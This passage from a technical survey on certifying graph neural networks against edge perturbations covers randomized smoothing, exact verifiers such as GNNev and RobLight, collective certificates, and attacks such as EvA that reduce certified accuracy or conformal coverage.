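| Three additions | 99.9998% | 97.4% |

If the vote stays the same, deleting more edges at random makes certificates easier to get, because it also removes most of the edges the attacker added. But it leaves the model with less of the real graph. At $p_-=80\%$, an average node in Cora-ML keeps about 1.2 of its real edges and gains 2.8 random ones. Raising $p_+$ would show the model more new edges but add still more noise.

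The difficulty with additions is not just a weakness of the method, because a few added links often do change the prediction.

Certificates for deletions can still help against an attacker who adds edges. If the received graph contains up to three forged edges, deleting them restores the clean graph, so a certificate for up to three deletions guarantees that the forged edges have not changed the prediction. Bojchevski and colleagues certified many more nodes against deletions when the random changes only deleted edges ($p_+=0$).

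The exact vote shares are unknown, so the method estimates them from a sample. Bojchevski and colleagues used a million random graphs and a confidence level of 99%, which means that each certificate has up to a 1% chance of being invalid. With $p_-=40\%$, even a unanimous vote over a million graphs would not certify three additions at this confidence level. Calculating the certificate from the vote is quick and takes no longer for larger graphs, so most of the computing time goes to running the GNN a million times.

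In tests on node features, such as the words in a paper, using separate probabilities for deletions and additions let the certificates cover many more changes. With one probability of 10% for all changes, the certificates for a GCN covered an average of 2.0 added or deleted words. With $p_-=80\%$ and $p_+=1\%$, they covered 12.7 deletions or 4.9 additions. For edge changes, APPNP had more certified nodes than the GCN, and GAT had the fewest. Bojchevski and colleagues concluded that none of these models was really robust, especially to edge changes.

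### Searching every possible change

An exact verifier works directly with a trained GNN's weights, so its proof applies to the original model. *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* (Liu, Lu and Kwiatkowska, 2025) presents GNNev, which expresses the question as a set of constraints. A variable that is 0 or 1 represents each edge the attacker may change. The constraints describe the calculations in every layer and require another class to score at least as high as the predicted class. Any solution is an attack, so the node is safe if a solver proves that none exists.

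GNNev speeds up the search by limiting the values each variable can take. Suppose a node adds up the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 from its neighbours, and the attacker can delete two edges. At least three neighbours must remain, so the sum cannot fall below 6. GNNev also starts with only the last layer, letting its inputs take any value within their limits. If no attack exists even with this extra freedom, the node is safe and GNNev can stop. Otherwise, it adds the previous layer and tries again.

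The verifier SCIP-MPNN, from 2024, handles only GNNs that sum the messages from a node's neighbours. For node classification, it covers only deletions and checks the predicted class against just one other class. GNNev also supports averages and maxima, and it can check all classes. On the simpler task that both support, GNNev settled all 2,708 nodes in Cora with a three-layer GNN and budgets of up to 50 deletions. It averaged 5 to 8 seconds per node, compared with about 14 for SCIP-MPNN.

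Lu, Tan and Benedikt (2025), in *Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing*, replace the general-purpose solver with a search designed for GNNs. Their tool, RobLight, works as follows:

1. Treat every edge that the attacker may change as undecided.
2. Classify the target on the graph closest to the original that fits the decisions made so far. If the prediction changes, this graph is an attack.
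3. Otherwise, calculate upper and lower limits for the scores across all the remaining graphs. If the predicted class must stay ahead, this branch of the search is safe.
4. If neither test gives an answer, choose an undecided edge near the target. Search the graphs where the edge has changed, then those where it has not.

Lu and colleagues tested a four-layer GNN that sums the messages from each node's neighbours. They checked every node in Cora against budgets of 1, 2, 5 and 10 edge deletions, which gave 10,832 cases. RobLight solved 10,826 of them within five minutes each, taking 0.22 seconds on average for those it solved. GNNev solved 8,122, at an average of 23 seconds.

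RobLight can also find exactly how many deletions a prediction withstands. The table shows the results for the same type of GNN on Cora.

| Deletions the prediction withstands | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 580 | 21% |
| One | 349 | 13% |
| Two | 172 | 6% |
| Three to seven | 143 | 5% |
| Any number | 1,447 | 53% |
| Not settled within ten minutes | 17 | 1% |

More than half of the predictions thus survive any combination of deletions. However, this version of Cora keeps the direction of citations, and each paper has only two incoming edges on average, so there is often little to delete. The results also don't cover additions, which do far more harm.

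Exact verification is difficult when an attacker can add edges, because there are so many possible additions. Cora has 5,429 edges, but an edge could join about 7.3 million ordered pairs of papers. In the worst case, the search time doubles with each extra edge the attacker may change. GNNev's node-classification tests of added edges therefore allowed only one new incoming edge per node, chosen at random in advance. The proofs cover only these edges, and a real attacker would not choose at random. Such proofs would be more useful if a developer could list the links an attacker can actually create.

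A proof also depends on correct software. Lu and colleagues did not test SCIP-MPNN with the commercial solver Gurobi because that version can wrongly report that no attack exists. Liu and colleagues point out that methods based on this kind of solver, unlike RobLight, can produce a record of the proof for another program to check.

The next table compares the methods. "Largest graph" refers to node classification.

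| Method | Models | Edge changes covered | Largest graph | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PageRank | models based on PageRank, label propagation | additions and deletions; exact only with limits per node | 19,717 nodes | seconds per run with 10,000 changeable edges |
| Smoothing | any GNN, in smoothed form | additions and deletions anywhere, with a total limit for each | 19,717 nodes | one million runs of the GNN |
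| GNNev | GNNs using sums, averages or maxima; tested with three layers | deletions, and additions from a list | 45,954 nodes, with 1,000 targets | up to five minutes per node |
| RobLight | similar GNNs; tested with four layers | deletions in the node tests | 3,312 nodes | under half a second per case on average on citation graphs |

GNNev is less scalable than its largest test graph suggests. That graph is a network of Yelp reviews, but each target had at most 200 nodes within three steps. Classifying whole graphs is harder because every node affects the result. On ENZYMES, a set of molecular graphs with 33 nodes on average, GNNev settled only 152 of 600 cases with a budget of five deletions.

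Liu and colleagues also cite a 2024 smoothing method that certifies predictions against node injection.

### One graph for all targets

The certificates so far consider each node separately. If an attacker can flip any one of 100 predictions with three edge changes, none of those predictions has a certificate for a budget of three. But the model classifies all 100 nodes on the same graph, and the attacker may need different changes for each node, so three changes may not be enough to flip all 100 predictions at once.

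*Collective Robustness Certificates* (2023) uses this fact to prove how many predictions must survive an attack. Suppose each of the 100 predictions is certified against two changes, and no edge change can affect more than one prediction. Flipping a prediction then takes at least three changes, so an attacker with twelve can flip at most four. At least 96 predictions must survive, although none is individually certified against twelve changes.

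A collective certificate combines existing certificates with the fact that an edge change can affect a GNN's predictions only within a limited distance. It works with different models and types of certificate, and in experiments it gave much stronger guarantees than certifying each node separately. The benefit should be smaller when the targets' neighbourhoods overlap, because one change can then affect many predictions. It also does not identify which predictions will survive, so it is better suited to a system that needs good overall accuracy than to one that must protect a particular account.

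### Attacking the guarantees

An attacker can also try to reduce the share of nodes whose predictions are certified. Akhondzadeh and colleagues did this to sparsity-aware smoothing with EvA, their genetic search. They attacked an adversarially trained GPRGNN on Cora-ML, where each certificate covered up to three edge deletions and no additions. The random changes used $p_-=40\%$ and $p_+=0.1\%$, as in the worked example.

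At these settings, a node needs about 96.8% of the votes for a certificate but only a majority to keep its predicted class. EvA therefore searches for edge changes that push as many nodes as possible below the certificate threshold. A node whose vote falls from 98% to 90% loses its certificate but keeps its predicted class.

To save time, EvA reuses the random graphs from the clean input and redraws only the edges it changed. With a 5% budget, it lowered certified accuracy below an MLP's accuracy but left the smoothed model's ordinary accuracy unchanged. A developer who checked only accuracy on labelled test nodes would therefore not notice the attack.

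This does not refute any guarantee, because a certificate issued on the clean graph covers at most three deletions and EvA makes many more changes than that. Any certificates that remain on the attacked graph are also valid. The harm is that the defender can certify fewer predictions, which matters if the system sends uncertified cases to human reviewers or refuses to act on them.

EvA can also attack conformal prediction, which gives each node a set of possible classes instead of a single one. Conformal prediction uses a separate group of labelled nodes to decide how large the sets must be to contain the true class at a chosen rate, such as 90%. This rate, called coverage, holds on average for new nodes if they are statistically interchangeable with the labelled group.

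Akhondzadeh and colleagues' attack, EvA, changed edges so that the nodes under attack no longer resembled the labelled group. The attacker did not know which nodes the defender would use for calibration, so EvA used all the nodes left unlabelled in training as a stand-in. Coverage on Cora-ML dropped quickly as the budget grew, though more slowly for an adversarially trained GCN. In a second attack, EvA made the prediction sets larger, and so less informative, for both ordinary and adversarially trained models.

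Under the first of these attacks, the sets contain the true class less often than guaranteed, because the attack breaks the assumption behind the guarantee. The mathematical result still holds, but it no longer applies to the attacked graph.

Certificates can also help an attacker choose targets. In *Turning Strengths into Weaknesses*, Wang, Pang and Dong (2023) use smoothing to estimate how many edge changes each node can provably withstand. They then give nodes with smaller certified budgets more weight in the attack's loss, which directs more of the changes at predictions that are likely to flip easily. The method works with existing attacks such as PGD, and Wang and colleagues report that it made those attacks substantially more effective.

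The tanh-margin loss also directs an attack towards vulnerable nodes, but it uses the model's scores on the current graph, whereas a certificate reflects how stable the prediction is across many random versions of the graph. The certificate gives only a lower bound on a node's robustness, so a node with a small certified budget may still be hard to attack. If it is, giving it extra weight wastes some of the attacker's changes.
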